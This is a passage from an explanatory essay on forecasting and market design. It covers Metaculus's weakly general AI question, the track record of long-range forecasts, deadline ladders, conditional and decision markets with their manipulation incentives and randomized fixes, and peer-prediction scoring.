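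*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) asks Metaculus forecasters for a date and stays open until January 1, 2200. The criteria, which Our World in Data (2023) reproduces in part, require one unified system to pass four tests. The system must reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize", a medal in a contest for human-like chatbots. It must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense through ambiguous sentences. It must reach the 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section from images of the pages. It must also learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play.

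Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) depended directly on the prize, which had held its last contest in 2019. It resolved Ambiguous in March 2025, when the median forecast was still July 2031. The weakly general AI question stayed open because it requires only a test of the Loebner type, but people can still disagree about what that type is.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* reports that in the 2018 finals, four judges each questioned a bot and a human for 25 minutes in each of four rounds, and that a bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. Metaculus's administrators have said they read the criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. In a later experiment, participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, but their conversations lasted only five minutes.

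Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests as passed, leaving only the Atari game. He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. The criteria require a single system, so this tally doesn't settle even those three, although one recent model could probably pass both written tests.

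An early version of the SAT criterion also required that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. That was a reasonable guard against memorization in 2020. Developers now train models on huge collections of web text that they rarely publish, so outsiders can't check whether a model meets the limit, and most leading models have probably exceeded it.

Critics disagree about whether the criteria are too strict or too loose. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that the question "seems resolved in spirit" since 2020 and stays open only because of the Atari game. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity* points out that fine-tuning an existing language model on these tests could satisfy the wording without making the model more general. Both complaints seem right. The tests were meant to indicate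 generality, but they became poor indicators once developers built systems with a different mix of strengths than the question's author had imagined.

Metaculus seems to have later softened even the question's title, to "weakly general AI". The page's address still contains the words "artificial general intelligence", and early copies of the criteria define that term.

According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median forecast was 2050 in early 2020, then moved to October 2042, and about a year after that to January 2026. A 2026 copy of Metaculus's page lists the question as still open, with a median of September 3, 2027. The forecast date had moved more than a year and a half later while AI systems kept improving. As with the Angry Birds question, forecasters may now be predicting when somebody will bother to run the Atari test. They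 may also be predicting how the administrators will rule on the chatbot test.

### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Luke Muehlhauser learned little from past forecasts of ten years or more. Many were too vague to judge, few came with probabilities, and most had no simple baseline to compare them with. According to Open Philanthropy's version of the review, even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if an agency stops measuring the variable reliably.

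One of the clearer forecasts Muehlhauser quotes, made in 1980, was that the world's population would grow 55%, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4% too high. Whether that counts as a success depends on what it is compared with. Extending the mid-1970s growth rate of a little under 2% a year would have given around 6.5 billion, which is only slightly worse.

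Better evidence requires recording probabilities and waiting for the outcomes. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analyzes expert judgments from 1988 and 1997 about the risk of certain changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. It covers variables that rarely change, chosen to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes in national borders.

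This is evidence that expertise can help at long range in some fields, though it doesn't establish that long-range forecasts are accurate in general. If borders changed in 5% of cases (an invented figure), someone who knew nothing about any country and always forecast 5% would expect a Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05. A good score on slow-moving variables is therefore easy to get, and the comparison between specialists and generalists is more informative. The study also took unusually long. Tetlock and colleagues analyzed the results and wrote them up in 2022 and 2023, some 35 years after the first forecasts.

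The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered even longer horizons. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast events by dates up to 2100, argued in teams and revised their answers. *Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Existential Risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance and the median expert 6%. Months of argument did little to close the gap. The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay participants based on the outcomes, so for some questions they rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

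The tournament also included questions about the next few years, partly to find out whether one group deserved more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) checked the forecasts on those that had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to an AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. But across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy was not clearly related to how much risk they saw by 2100.

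The experts' lead on AI is only a weak reason to take their view of AI risk more seriously. The AI questions were few and closely related, so most of their lead comes from a single surprise, that AI improved faster than expected. Someone could also predict the pace of progress correctly and still misjudge its dangers.

### One question, several deadlines

A platform can get some outcomes sooner by asking the same question with several deadlines. Tetlock's experts estimated risks over 5, 10 and 25 years, and Polymarket often lists a separate contract for each deadline. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) call such a series a deadline ladder in *Whether Is Not When*. An event that happens by February has also happened by December, so the contract with the later deadline should never have a lower price.

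A ladder separates two beliefs that a single price combines: whether something will happen, and when. One week before the US struck Iran on February 28, 2026, three of the contracts on a strike had these prices:

| Deadline | Price | Chance of a strike by then, if one came by December 31 |
|---|---|---|
| February 28 | 20 cents | 0.20 / 0.75 ≈ 27% |
| March 31 | 63 cents | 0.63 / 0.75 = 84% |
| December 31 | 75 cents | 100% |

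Someone who saw only the first contract would have thought that traders considered a strike unlikely. In fact they expected one, but later.

Fan and colleagues score a ladder by the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the period in which the event happened. A perfect score is 0, and worse scores are more negative. That probability is the chance that the event happens multiplied by the chance that it falls in that period if it does happen, so the logarithm is the sum of one term for the event and one for its timing. With these three prices, the strike's score is log₂ 0.20 = log₂ 0.75 + log₂ 0.27, or −2.3 = −0.4 − 1.9, so most of the error was in the timing.

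The same was true more widely. Fan and colleagues used Polymarket trades through September 2026 to compute daily scores for 282 ladders on geopolitical conflicts. Prices carried 0.25 bits a day more information than simple reference forecasts about whether an event would happen, and 0.04 bits more about when, so only about an eighth of the added information concerned timing. The timing figure may be zero, because the ladders came from just 45 conflicts or similar storylines and the uncertainty interval is wide. Traders nevertheless won and lost more money over dates ($836 million) than over whether the events would happen ($662 million).

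The study also followed 208 unscheduled events that happened. One day before the first report of each event, the most heavily traded contract was priced at 50 cents or more for 56% of the events that had a contract trading. For 51 scheduled central-bank decisions, the figure was 100%. Military strikes and ceasefires were especially hard to predict, with a median price of 32 cents.

Using a whole ladder helps with near-term warnings. When Fan and colleagues used it to estimate the chance of an event within seven days, the Brier score was 0.033, compared with 0.062 for the price of the single contract with the nearest suitable deadline. An event followed within seven days on 3.9% of days, so a constant forecast of 3.9% would have scored about 0.038. The ladder was slightly better than that constant forecast, while the single price was worse, mostly because the contract's deadline was often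 more than a week away.

These ladders mostly covered weeks or months, and the method does not adjust for the time value of money. On a ladder that ran for decades, discounting would lower the later prices most and make a distant event look less likely than traders believed it was.

Counting early deadlines also overstates the evidence they provide. The strike on Iran resolved 18 contracts at once, but those results reflect a single surprise. For a slow risk, a year without the event is only weak evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 40% chance within ten years and another gives it 10%, each with the risk spread evenly. Their chances for the first year are about 5% and 1%. If nothing happens that year, the odds favoring the first forecaster over the second fall by only 4%. Even after ten years without the event, they fall by just a third, from 1:1 to 2:3.

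Early indicators, such as the question clusters and conditional trees described earlier, can provide more outcomes in the meantime, but these are useful only if the indicators predict the later event.

### Someone to decide in 2050

Some long-running questions name a fallback source. For example, the Manifold market *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?* relies on Long Bets, a site for long-term wagers, "or an equivalent test if Longbets no longer exists". If the result is ambiguous, Manifold's moderators may decide by consensus or void the market. A fallback works well for a temperature record that several agencies publish, but less well for a test, because someone has to decide what counts as equivalent.

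A named adjudicator can do that. If people disagree about whether a system meets the criteria for weakly general AI, the question's author and two AI experts are to decide by majority vote. They can judge whether a new chatbot test is a fair replacement for the Loebner Prize; a list of sources written in 2020 could not have settled that. But the question can stay open until 2200, and its author will not live that long.

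People also leave much sooner than that. RemNi, who created the Manifold market *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, deleted their account before it resolved, leaving a set of related markets without a resolver. A moderator who took over choosing the criteria disclosed that they were betting heavily on No. The traders then had to choose between definitions of AGI, including a demanding Turing test and an AI that could replace a remote worker. The moderator leaned towards the Turing test, against their own bet, because it seemed easier to satisfy. That was honorable, but avoiding the appearance of bias is a poor reason to choose a definition.

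Naming an office as adjudicator is safer than naming a person, with a rule for replacing the officeholder and a ban on the officeholder betting on the question. Question writers should also record what the question is meant to measure, so that an adjudicator in 2050 knows what to preserve if the original tests no longer make sense. These steps help keep the question resolvable as its tests become outdated, but, as with Metaculus's Resolution Council, forecasters have to predict how the adjudicator will rule as well as what will happen.

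### Paying people before the answer is known

None of this gives a 60-year-old much reason to work hard on a forecast about 2070. One response is to settle contracts periodically at the current price. Suppose a trader buys Yes at 40 cents and the price is 50 cents a year later. The exchange credits the trader with 10 cents and resets the contract at 50 cents. If the price falls to 45 cents in the second year, the trader pays back 5 cents. When the question resolves, the last payment is the difference between the contract's final value and the price at the previous settlement. Someone who holds the contract throughout gets the same total as without the yearly payments, because the payments add up to the final value minus 40 cents.

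Someone who leaves after a year keeps the 10 cents whatever happens in 2070. This solves the problem of forecasters leaving before the question resolves, but it rewards them for predicting next year's price. If they expect hype to raise the price to 60 cents, buying at 40 is profitable even if they think the event has a 5% chance. A trader can also manipulate the price on settlement day, so an exchange would do better to settle at the average price over several weeks.

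Prices stay tied to the event when traders expect the question to be resolved, because each buyer has to find a later buyer and the last one is paid according to what happened. The tie is weaker when the final date is further away, and it breaks if traders expect the question to become unresolvable. In *SAVE 2050*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose this kind of staged scoring, along with interim indicators, for a platform that would collect forecasts as far ahead as 2050. They would label the results provisional and keep them separate from outcomes checked against facts. They haven't tested the scheme.

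Periodic settlement might also free some of the money traders have tied up, if they had to deposit only enough to cover the price's likely movement before the next payment. That is risky for contracts whose price can jump. The contract on a US strike on Iran by February 28 traded at 7 cents one day before the strike and then paid a dollar. An exchange that had let sellers deposit 20 cents per contract would have covered only 20 cents of that 93-cent rise, leaving it 73 cents short on each contract.

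## Conditional questions whose condition never comes true

A conditional question asks what will happen if something else happens first, and a platform scores it only if that condition comes true. Otherwise the platform voids the question and returns any stakes, as it might with an ambiguous question, except that everyone knows the rule in advance. A voided question never gets an answer, whereas a question about 2050 usually will if people wait long enough.

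Marginal Revolution's *from prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) gives an example about Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate. One contract pays a dollar if Platner drops out and the Democrats win the seat, but returns the stake if he stays in the race. A second contract pays a dollar if he stays in and the Democrats win, but returns the stake if he drops out. Because of the refund, a trader in the first contract needs a view only on how the race would go without Platner, not on whether he will quit.

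The price therefore estimates a conditional probability, as in other markets that return stakes. An unlikely condition doesn't change the break-even price, but it reduces the expected profit from correcting a wrong price. If Platner has a 10% chance of dropping out, buying the first contract for 10 cents below its break-even price gains only 1 cent on average.

Traders may not bother to bet for such a small expected profit, especially if their money earns no interest while they wait for a likely refund. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the Manifold newsletter, gives the example of a bet on whether there would be a war by 2030 if a certain candidate won an election. The candidate has a 50% chance of winning, the bet costs 50 cents, and the trader thinks the chance of war if the candidate wins is 80%. The article concludes that a savings account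 paying 4% would be better. That seems slightly too pessimistic, since the bet returns 30% on average and five years of interest would return about 22%. But if the candidate had only a 10% chance of winning, the bet's average return would fall to 6%.

Voiding also reduces the number of scored outcomes. If each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, it takes about 5,200 conditional questions to get the 520 scored outcomes needed to tell the earlier 70% and 60% forecasters apart. Conditional trees have the same drawback because events follow only one path, and the forecasts on every other branch go unscored.

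### When forecasts decide which option gets tested

None of this gives forecasters a reason to lie, as long as their forecasts don't affect whether the condition comes true. Forecasts do affect this in a decision market, where someone chooses among options based on the prices in a set of conditional markets, one for each option. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999 and later suggested using them to govern countries. In this system, which he calls futarchy, voters decide what counts as a good outcome, and the government adopts the policies with the best market forecasts.

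In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to hire one of two developers, A and B. The manager opens one market on whether A would finish a project on time if hired, and another on whether B would. The manager then hires the developer with the better forecast and voids the market on the other.

Suppose the forecasts are 80% for A and 30% for B. An expert knows that the forecast for A is right but that B's real chance is 70%. The manager pays experts 1,000 dollars for each point they improve the Brier score of the forecast they replace, and charges them the same amount for each point they worsen it.

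If the expert honestly raises B to 70%, A is still ahead, so the manager hires A and voids the market on B. The expert then earns nothing for correcting a 40-percentage-point error. The expert earns more by raising B to 70% and also lowering A to 60%. The manager then hires B and voids the market on A, so nobody checks the false forecast for A. On B, the expert gains 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40 points if the project finishes on time and loses 0.40 if it doesn't. The expected gain is 0.7 × 0.40 − 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.16 points, or 160 dollars. The manager ends up with a 70% chance of finishing on time instead of 80%.

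In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can ensure that experts in the market do best by being honest. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that traders neither gain nor lose money in a void market, so manipulating it ends up costing nothing.

The expert could also leave A alone and exaggerate B's chance to 81%. This earns slightly less, 0.16 − (0.81 − 0.70)² ≈ 0.148 points, but it is harder for others to undo. If the expert has lowered A to 60%, a later expert who knows the truth can restore it to 80%, and because the manager then hires A, the correction earns 0.04 points on average. Nobody has the same reason to restore B from 81% to 70%, because A would then be ahead and the manager would void B's market, so the correction would earn nothing.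 Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) point out this difference in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*.

They also simulated decision markets with simple learning programs. Each program drew a ball from one of two urns and forecast how likely each urn was to hold mostly red balls, which the decision maker wanted. When the decision maker always took the urn with the higher forecast, some programs working alone learned to understate the other urn's chances after drawing a red ball. Most kept forecasting honestly, although this earned them less reward. When three programs forecast in turn, the first learned to exaggerate and received most of the reward, but the other two corrected it so well that the final forecasts were accurate.

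This is only mildly reassuring. Wang and Pfeiffer think the programs kept reporting truthfully because their learning method has trouble finding profitable lies, but a person with money at stake could find one with a few lines of arithmetic.

### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues solve the incentive problem by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing each payment by the chosen option's probability. For example, the manager could choose at random, with a 95% chance of picking the favorite and a 5% chance of picking the other developer.

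After the honest correction, A is the favorite and B has a 5% chance. If the dice select B, the manager multiplies the payment by 1 / 0.05 = 20, so the expert gains or loses 8 points instead of 0.4. The expected gain is

0.05 × 20 × 0.16 = 0.16 points.

The 5% cancels out, so the expert expects the same reward as if the manager were certain to hire B. Lying about A can now reduce the expert's reward, because the dice might select A and expose the lie.

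| Expert's new forecasts | Favorite | Expected gain if the manager always hires the favorite | Expected gain with the dice and scaled payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 80%, B 70% (honest) | A | 0 | 0.160 |
| A 60%, B 70% | B | 0.160 | 0.120 |
| A 80%, B 81% | B | 0.148 | 0.148 |

Chen and colleagues also proved that honest forecasting can't be the uniquely best strategy if any option has no chance of being selected. Suppose two experts agree about candidate A but disagree about candidate B, whom the manager will never hire. Both experts expect the same payment for any given forecast, because B's performance will never be observed. So no payment rule can make both experts expect to earn more by reporting their own opinion of B than by reporting the other's.

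To get honest forecasts, the manager has to make some deliberately bad choices. In the example, this lowers the chance of success only slightly, from 80% to 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 70% = 79.5%. If B's real chance were 10%, the overall chance of success would fall to 76.5%. When the options are medical treatments, a 5% chance of choosing one that everybody expects to fail would be very hard to defend.

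Lowering B's chance to 1% would reduce bad choices but multiply payments by 100. Even at 5%, payments vary widely. The honest expert gets nothing 95% of the time, receives 8,000 dollars 3.5% of the time, and owes 8,000 dollars the other 1.5%. The standard deviation is about 1,780 dollars, eleven times the expected gain of 160 dollars.

A budget therefore limits how rarely the manager can choose an unpopular option. Chen and colleagues calculate the lowest chance the manager can afford to give an option by dividing the largest possible payment, before scaling, by the budget. For B, that payment is 400 dollars, so a manager with 8,000 dollars has to give B at least a 400 / 8,000 = 5% chance. The favorite can have the remaining probability.

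The proof assumes that experts think about one forecast at a time and care only about their expected payment, not about who gets the job. An expert who is B's cousin, for example, might still lie. The manager must also keep the promise to follow the dice roll, and Chen and colleagues concede that this promise isn't credible because managers prefer faster developers. If experts expect the manager to ignore an unwelcome roll, B has no real chance of getting the job, and experts have the same incentive to lie as before.

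### Contracts without refunds

Most traders are used to buying contracts rather than editing a shared forecast and possibly owing money later. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, therefore apply the same remedy through contracts. A winning contract pays one dollar divided by the chance that the decision maker would pick the option it covers. If B has a 5% chance of being hired, a Yes contract on B pays 20 dollars when the manager hires B and the project finishes on time. Otherwise, including when the manager hires A, it pays nothing and the trader gets no refund.

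Someone who pays 30 cents for this contract and believes that B has a 70% chance expects to get 0.05 × 0.70 × $20 = 70 cents back. That is the same expected return as from an ordinary contract on B bought for 30 cents if the manager were certain to hire B. But the buyer loses the whole stake 96.5% of the time.

Traders can't lose more than they have paid, so the manager never has to collect 8,000 dollars from an expert. But the manager's potential loss has no limit, because traders can buy any number of contracts on an option that the dice then select. Wang and Pfeiffer show that having traders sell contracts to the manager instead would cap the manager's loss, but traders could then owe large sums again.

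### Scoring experts against other evidence

The manager could avoid leaving the choice partly to chance by paying experts to predict something other than the project's outcome. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose scoring them against a proxy, a separate piece of evidence correlated with the outcome and available whichever option the manager picks. For example, the manager could give both developers a short coding test and keep the results secret. Experts would forecast the results, and the manager would use those forecasts to estimate who was more likely to finish on time. Payments wouldn't depend on the hiring decision, so the manager could always hire the favorite.

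The drawback is a weaker incentive. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the evidence is positive two thirds of the time for a good option and one third of the time for a bad one. With a test this accurate, a developer with a 70% chance of finishing on time passes with probability 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/3 ≈ 57%, and one with a 30% chance passes with probability 43%. Correcting the forecast for B from 43% to 57% improves the expected Brier score by 0.018 points, a ninth of 0.16. The manager would have to pay nine times as much per point to keep the expected reward at 160 dollars. The expert would then gain or lose 1,200 dollars, much less than the 8,000 at stake with the dice.

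The proxy has to be independent evidence. If the coding test favors fast typists, experts earn money by predicting who types fast. The manager also has to report the results truthfully, even though a false report could save money. A manager without evidence could recruit one adviser, pay that person a share of the profits, and use the adviser's evidence as the proxy. The manager could instead pay two people according to how well their reports agree, an approach designed for questions whose outcome nobody will ever learn. Both variants fail if the participants collude.

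### Why a good forecast can be bad advice

Even honest forecasts can mislead a decision maker. The price in a conditional market estimates the chance of an outcome given that someone chooses an option. This can differ from the effect of choosing that option, because the choice may be evidence about the situation.

A hypothetical company is equally likely to be healthy or in hidden trouble. If it is healthy, its shares will be worth $100 if the board keeps the chief executive and $105 if the board fires them. If it is in trouble, the shares will be worth $60 and $65 respectively. Firing therefore adds $5 per share in either case. The directors know the company's condition but traders don't, and boards like this one fire the chief executive in 80% of troubled companies and 20% of healthy ones.

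Traders have to treat a firing as a sign of trouble. A share is worth an average of 73 dollars (0.2 × 105 + 0.8 × 65) if the board fires the chief executive, and 92 dollars (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60) if it doesn't. Someone who took these prices as advice would conclude that firing the chief executive lowers the value of a share by 19 dollars. All the traders were honest, and paying them more for accuracy would only bring the prices closer to 73 and 92.

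The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight has argued since 2022 that this makes ordinary decision markets unfit for choosing actions, even if the decision maker promises to follow the prices. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson quotes a coin example from Dynomight that a Manifold user turned into a real market.

Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Twenty-four hours before trading ends, the organizer reveals which kind coin B is, then flips whichever coin has the higher price. Contracts on that coin pay a dollar if it lands heads, and the organizer voids the market on the other coin.

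Before the reveal, A is slightly more likely to land heads. But someone who buys B early for less than a dollar can't lose money. If B always lands heads, its price rises, the organizer flips it, and the contract pays a dollar. If B always lands tails, its price collapses, the organizer flips A, and the buyer gets a refund. On Manifold, traders quickly bid B up to 90%.

Dynomight predicted the prices correctly, but those prices didn't lead to a bad decision. Everyone knew what B was by the time trading ended. The organizer's rule produces heads about 84% of the time (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60), much more often than always flipping A would.

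Another version of the example does produce bad decisions. Each day the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30. Drawing a 1 ends trading immediately, drawing a 2 reveals what B is, and any other number does nothing. The end and the reveal are equally likely to come first. A trader who buys B gets a refund only if the reveal comes first and B always lands tails, so the break-even price is

0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ 74 cents.

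If trading ends before the reveal, the organizer will therefore flip B, although A is the better coin. Here that lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But if B's chance of heads were 45%, B would still sell for 62 cents, more than A, and flipping it would lower the chance of heads by 15 points.

The Manifold newsletter's article compares these examples to gerrymandering, a problem that people can engineer in an otherwise reasonable system. It objects that real options rarely have known odds or a set date when the truth comes out. The point about dates isn't very convincing, because drug trial results and company earnings often come out on a known schedule.

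The article also describes a more successful decision market, in which Manifold's users played rock-paper-scissors against one person by making whichever move had the highest price. They won four games to three. Random moves would win a best-of-seven match half the time, so the result is little evidence that the method works, as the article more or less acknowledges.

### Hanson's conditions

Hanson agrees that prices in both coin markets are badly biased. He attributes the bias to decisions that use information that arrived after traders set the prices. In *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that a conditional price differs from a causal estimate only when the decision depends on information that the price doesn't reflect. His remedies aim to remove that difference.

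Decision makers can publish inside information or let the people who have it trade. If the directors in the earlier example traded on what they knew, the prices in a troubled company would settle near 65 dollars for firing the chief executive and 60 dollars for keeping them, and that 5-dollar difference is correct. Insider-trading law might prevent such trading at a listed company, and directors may have good reasons not to publish.

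Decision makers should also announce when they will decide, shortly before they do. Traders who know that the board will decide at noon, using noon's prices, don't have to worry about what the directors might learn in the afternoon. A decision maker who doesn't know when to decide can run a market before each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options.

Hanson built his chief executive example as a worst case and considers the problem rare overall. How rare it is depends on how often decision makers know something relevant that traders don't, as company directors nearly always do.

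He also suggests making some decisions at random. For example, the board could roll two dice and, if both show a one, flip a coin to decide whether to fire the chief executive. Traders' bets would count only if the coin was flipped. A coin flip reveals nothing about the company, so the prices would again differ by the correct amount, at 85 dollars for firing and 80 for keeping.

Because random firings are expensive, Hanson has proposed a cheaper version that randomly rejects about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. One reader asked whether the market would have to count only those random rejections, and the example suggests that it would. If the market counts every case in which the chief executive stays, randomly rejecting 5% of the firings the board wanted lowers the price for keeping the chief executive only from 92 dollars to about 91. If it counts only the random rejections,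 that price is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 dollars, exactly 5 dollars below the price for firing.

### Whether random choice is enough

Later critics of futarchy argue that randomization can't fix it. They are right that a few random decisions barely change the prices if the markets also count all the other decisions, as the move from 92 to 91 dollars illustrates. They also argue that markets that count only the random decisions are cheap to manipulate.

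In a hypothetical example, two companies compete for a government job. The government picks the company whose prediction market contracts trade at the higher price, except that 1% of the time it flips a coin. Bets on a company count only if the coin flip picks that company, so traders get a refund 99.5% of the time. The worse company expects to make a profit of $500,000 from the job. To raise its price, it buys 10 million contracts on itself at 10 cents more than they are worth. If those bets counted, it would lose $1 million on average, but they count only 0.5% of the time, so its expected loss is $5,000. Honest traders have little reason to bet against the company, since they would almost always get a refund too.

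This is a serious objection to refunds, but it doesn't apply to Wang and Pfeiffer's contracts. Buyers get no refund, and a winning contract pays more when the chance of selection is lower. A company that overpaid by 10 cents on 10 million of these contracts would expect to lose the full million, twice what the job is worth, and traders on the other side would expect to gain it.

Scaled payments also correct the price of coin B. Suppose the organizer flips the higher-priced coin 95% of the time, and a contract on that coin pays 1 / 0.95 dollars if the organizer flips it and it lands heads. If the reveal shows that B always lands heads, B will be the higher-priced coin. If B always lands tails, the contract pays nothing and the buyer gets no refund. Before the reveal, the contract is worth 0.59 × 0.95 × (1 / 0.95) = 59 cents, which matches B's actual chance of landing heads. So randomization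 can fix both the incentive problem and the causal one, as long as the decision depends only on prices and dice and the organizer can afford the occasional large payout.

The critics also argue that traders can create a misleading signal even if nobody has inside information. They imagine a proposal to build an enormous bronze bull in New York as a monument to prosperity. If traders believe that such a wasteful project would go ahead only in a strong economy, they will pay more for contracts that count only if the statue is built. The higher price then gets the statue approved, even though building it does more harm than good.

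This could happen in a market with refunds, but the argument assumes that approval and a strong economy go together and doesn't show how trading would produce that link. Traders who act just before the close can also see the prices that will decide the matter, so approval would tell them little new. This point is weaker if important news often arrives at the last minute. Hanson has said he hopes to run laboratory experiments on how to use conditional prices to make choices, which would be more informative than further invented examples.

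### What a record of choices leaves out

Even outside markets, a record of only the chosen options contains little information about the rejected ones. Suppose a manager hires 100 developers who each have a forecast 80% chance of finishing their projects on time, and rejects 400 who each have a forecast 30% chance. If 80 of those hired finish on time, the forecasts for them were accurate and the manager's record looks excellent. The record would look the same if 90% of the rejected developers would have finished on time, in which case the manager hired the wrong people.

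The manager might learn more by following the rejected developers' careers elsewhere, though other employers' projects may be easier or harder. Hiring a random 5% of the rejected developers would add 20 outcomes. If 14 of them finished on time, the 95% confidence interval for the whole rejected group would run from about 46% to 88%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the 30% forecasts were too low.

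## Scoring forecasts when no outcome will ever be known

A manager can get some evidence about rejected developers by hiring a few of them at random, but for many questions nobody can observe even a sample of outcomes. Nobody will ever know how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2020 under a federal mask mandate, because the government didn't impose one. To encourage careful answers to such questions, an organizer can use peer prediction, which pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's reports.

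The simplest method rewards two people if their answers match. In an online game from 2004, for example, two players saw the same image and earned points for typing the same label. This discourages players from sharing knowledge that few others have. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment methods, gives the example of a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognizes the species does better by typing "lynx", because the partner probably doesn't know it.

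### Turning a rating into a forecast

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) presents a way to avoid penalizing people for reporting unusual experiences. In its example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product satisfies 85% of buyers and a bad one satisfies 45%, so 65% of buyers are satisfied overall. A dissatisfied buyer should conclude that the product is probably bad, but that the next buyer still has a 54% chance of being satisfied. If the organizer pays buyers for matching the next buyer's report, this buyer will claim to be satisfied.

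The organizer instead treats each rating as a forecast of another buyer's rating. "Satisfied" counts as a 71% forecast that the other buyer will be satisfied, and "dissatisfied" counts as a 54% forecast, since these are the probabilities that an honest buyer would hold. The organizer then scores this forecast against the other buyer's actual rating with a proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic one that Metaculus uses. The dissatisfied buyer expects

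- 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69 for an honest report, and
- 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 ≈ −0.75 for a false one.

The organizer can add a constant to the scores so that nobody has to pay, and scale them up to cover the effort of writing a review. Buyers don't have to do this arithmetic, but the organizer has to know all the percentages.

Honesty is an equilibrium here, which means that no buyer gains by lying if everyone else is honest. But there are other equilibria, such as all buyers always reporting that they are satisfied. Each buyer then scores ln 0.71 ≈ −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 if they are all honest. A lone buyer who admits to being dissatisfied scores ln 0.54 ≈ −0.62. Buyers who work this out can score higher by all reporting satisfaction, which gives the organizer no information.

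### Answers that are more common than people expect

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need to know the percentages. The organizer asks each person for their own answer and for the share of other people they expect to give each answer. An answer earns

ln (actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

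Suppose a large crowd rates the product from the last example. Satisfied buyers predict that 29% of the crowd will be dissatisfied, and dissatisfied buyers predict 46%. If the product is bad, 55% are dissatisfied, compared with an average prediction of about 37.5%, so "dissatisfied" scores 0.38. If the product is good, only 15% are dissatisfied, compared with an average prediction of 31%, so it scores −0.73. A dissatisfied buyer thinks the product is 79% likely to be bad, and so expects to score about 0.15 for answering honestly and −0.19 for claiming to be satisfied, even though this buyer expects most of the crowd to be satisfied.

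The method works because people treat their own experience as evidence about everyone else's. It also needs a large crowd. Even then, people can earn at least as much by agreeing on a false answer as by answering truthfully.

### Predicting the other team

Forecasters usually report probabilities or quantities rather than categories. For these, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good track records into two teams that don't communicate. Each forecaster is penalized in proportion to (f − m)², where f is their forecast and m is the other team's median. Karger and colleagues' 2022 paper on existential risk recommended the method for long-range questions, among others.

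The two teams could avoid much of the work by all giving the same lazy answer. In one illustration, three forecasters win a prize if they all give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without any research, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after careful modeling, and they would win in each case. But if they know that one of them always does the careful modeling, and that careful modeling leads everyone to the same number, the other two have to do it as well. The proposal therefore relies on recruiting people who are known for their diligence. Team membership should also be anonymous, so that friends on opposite teams can't coordinate.

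Forecasters might also ignore evidence that the other team hasn't seen, such as an obscure article in a foreign language. Karger and colleagues reply that if each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%. This is too reassuring, because one opponent who finds the article won't move the team's median much without persuading many teammates that it matters.

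### Why honest forecasters would hedge

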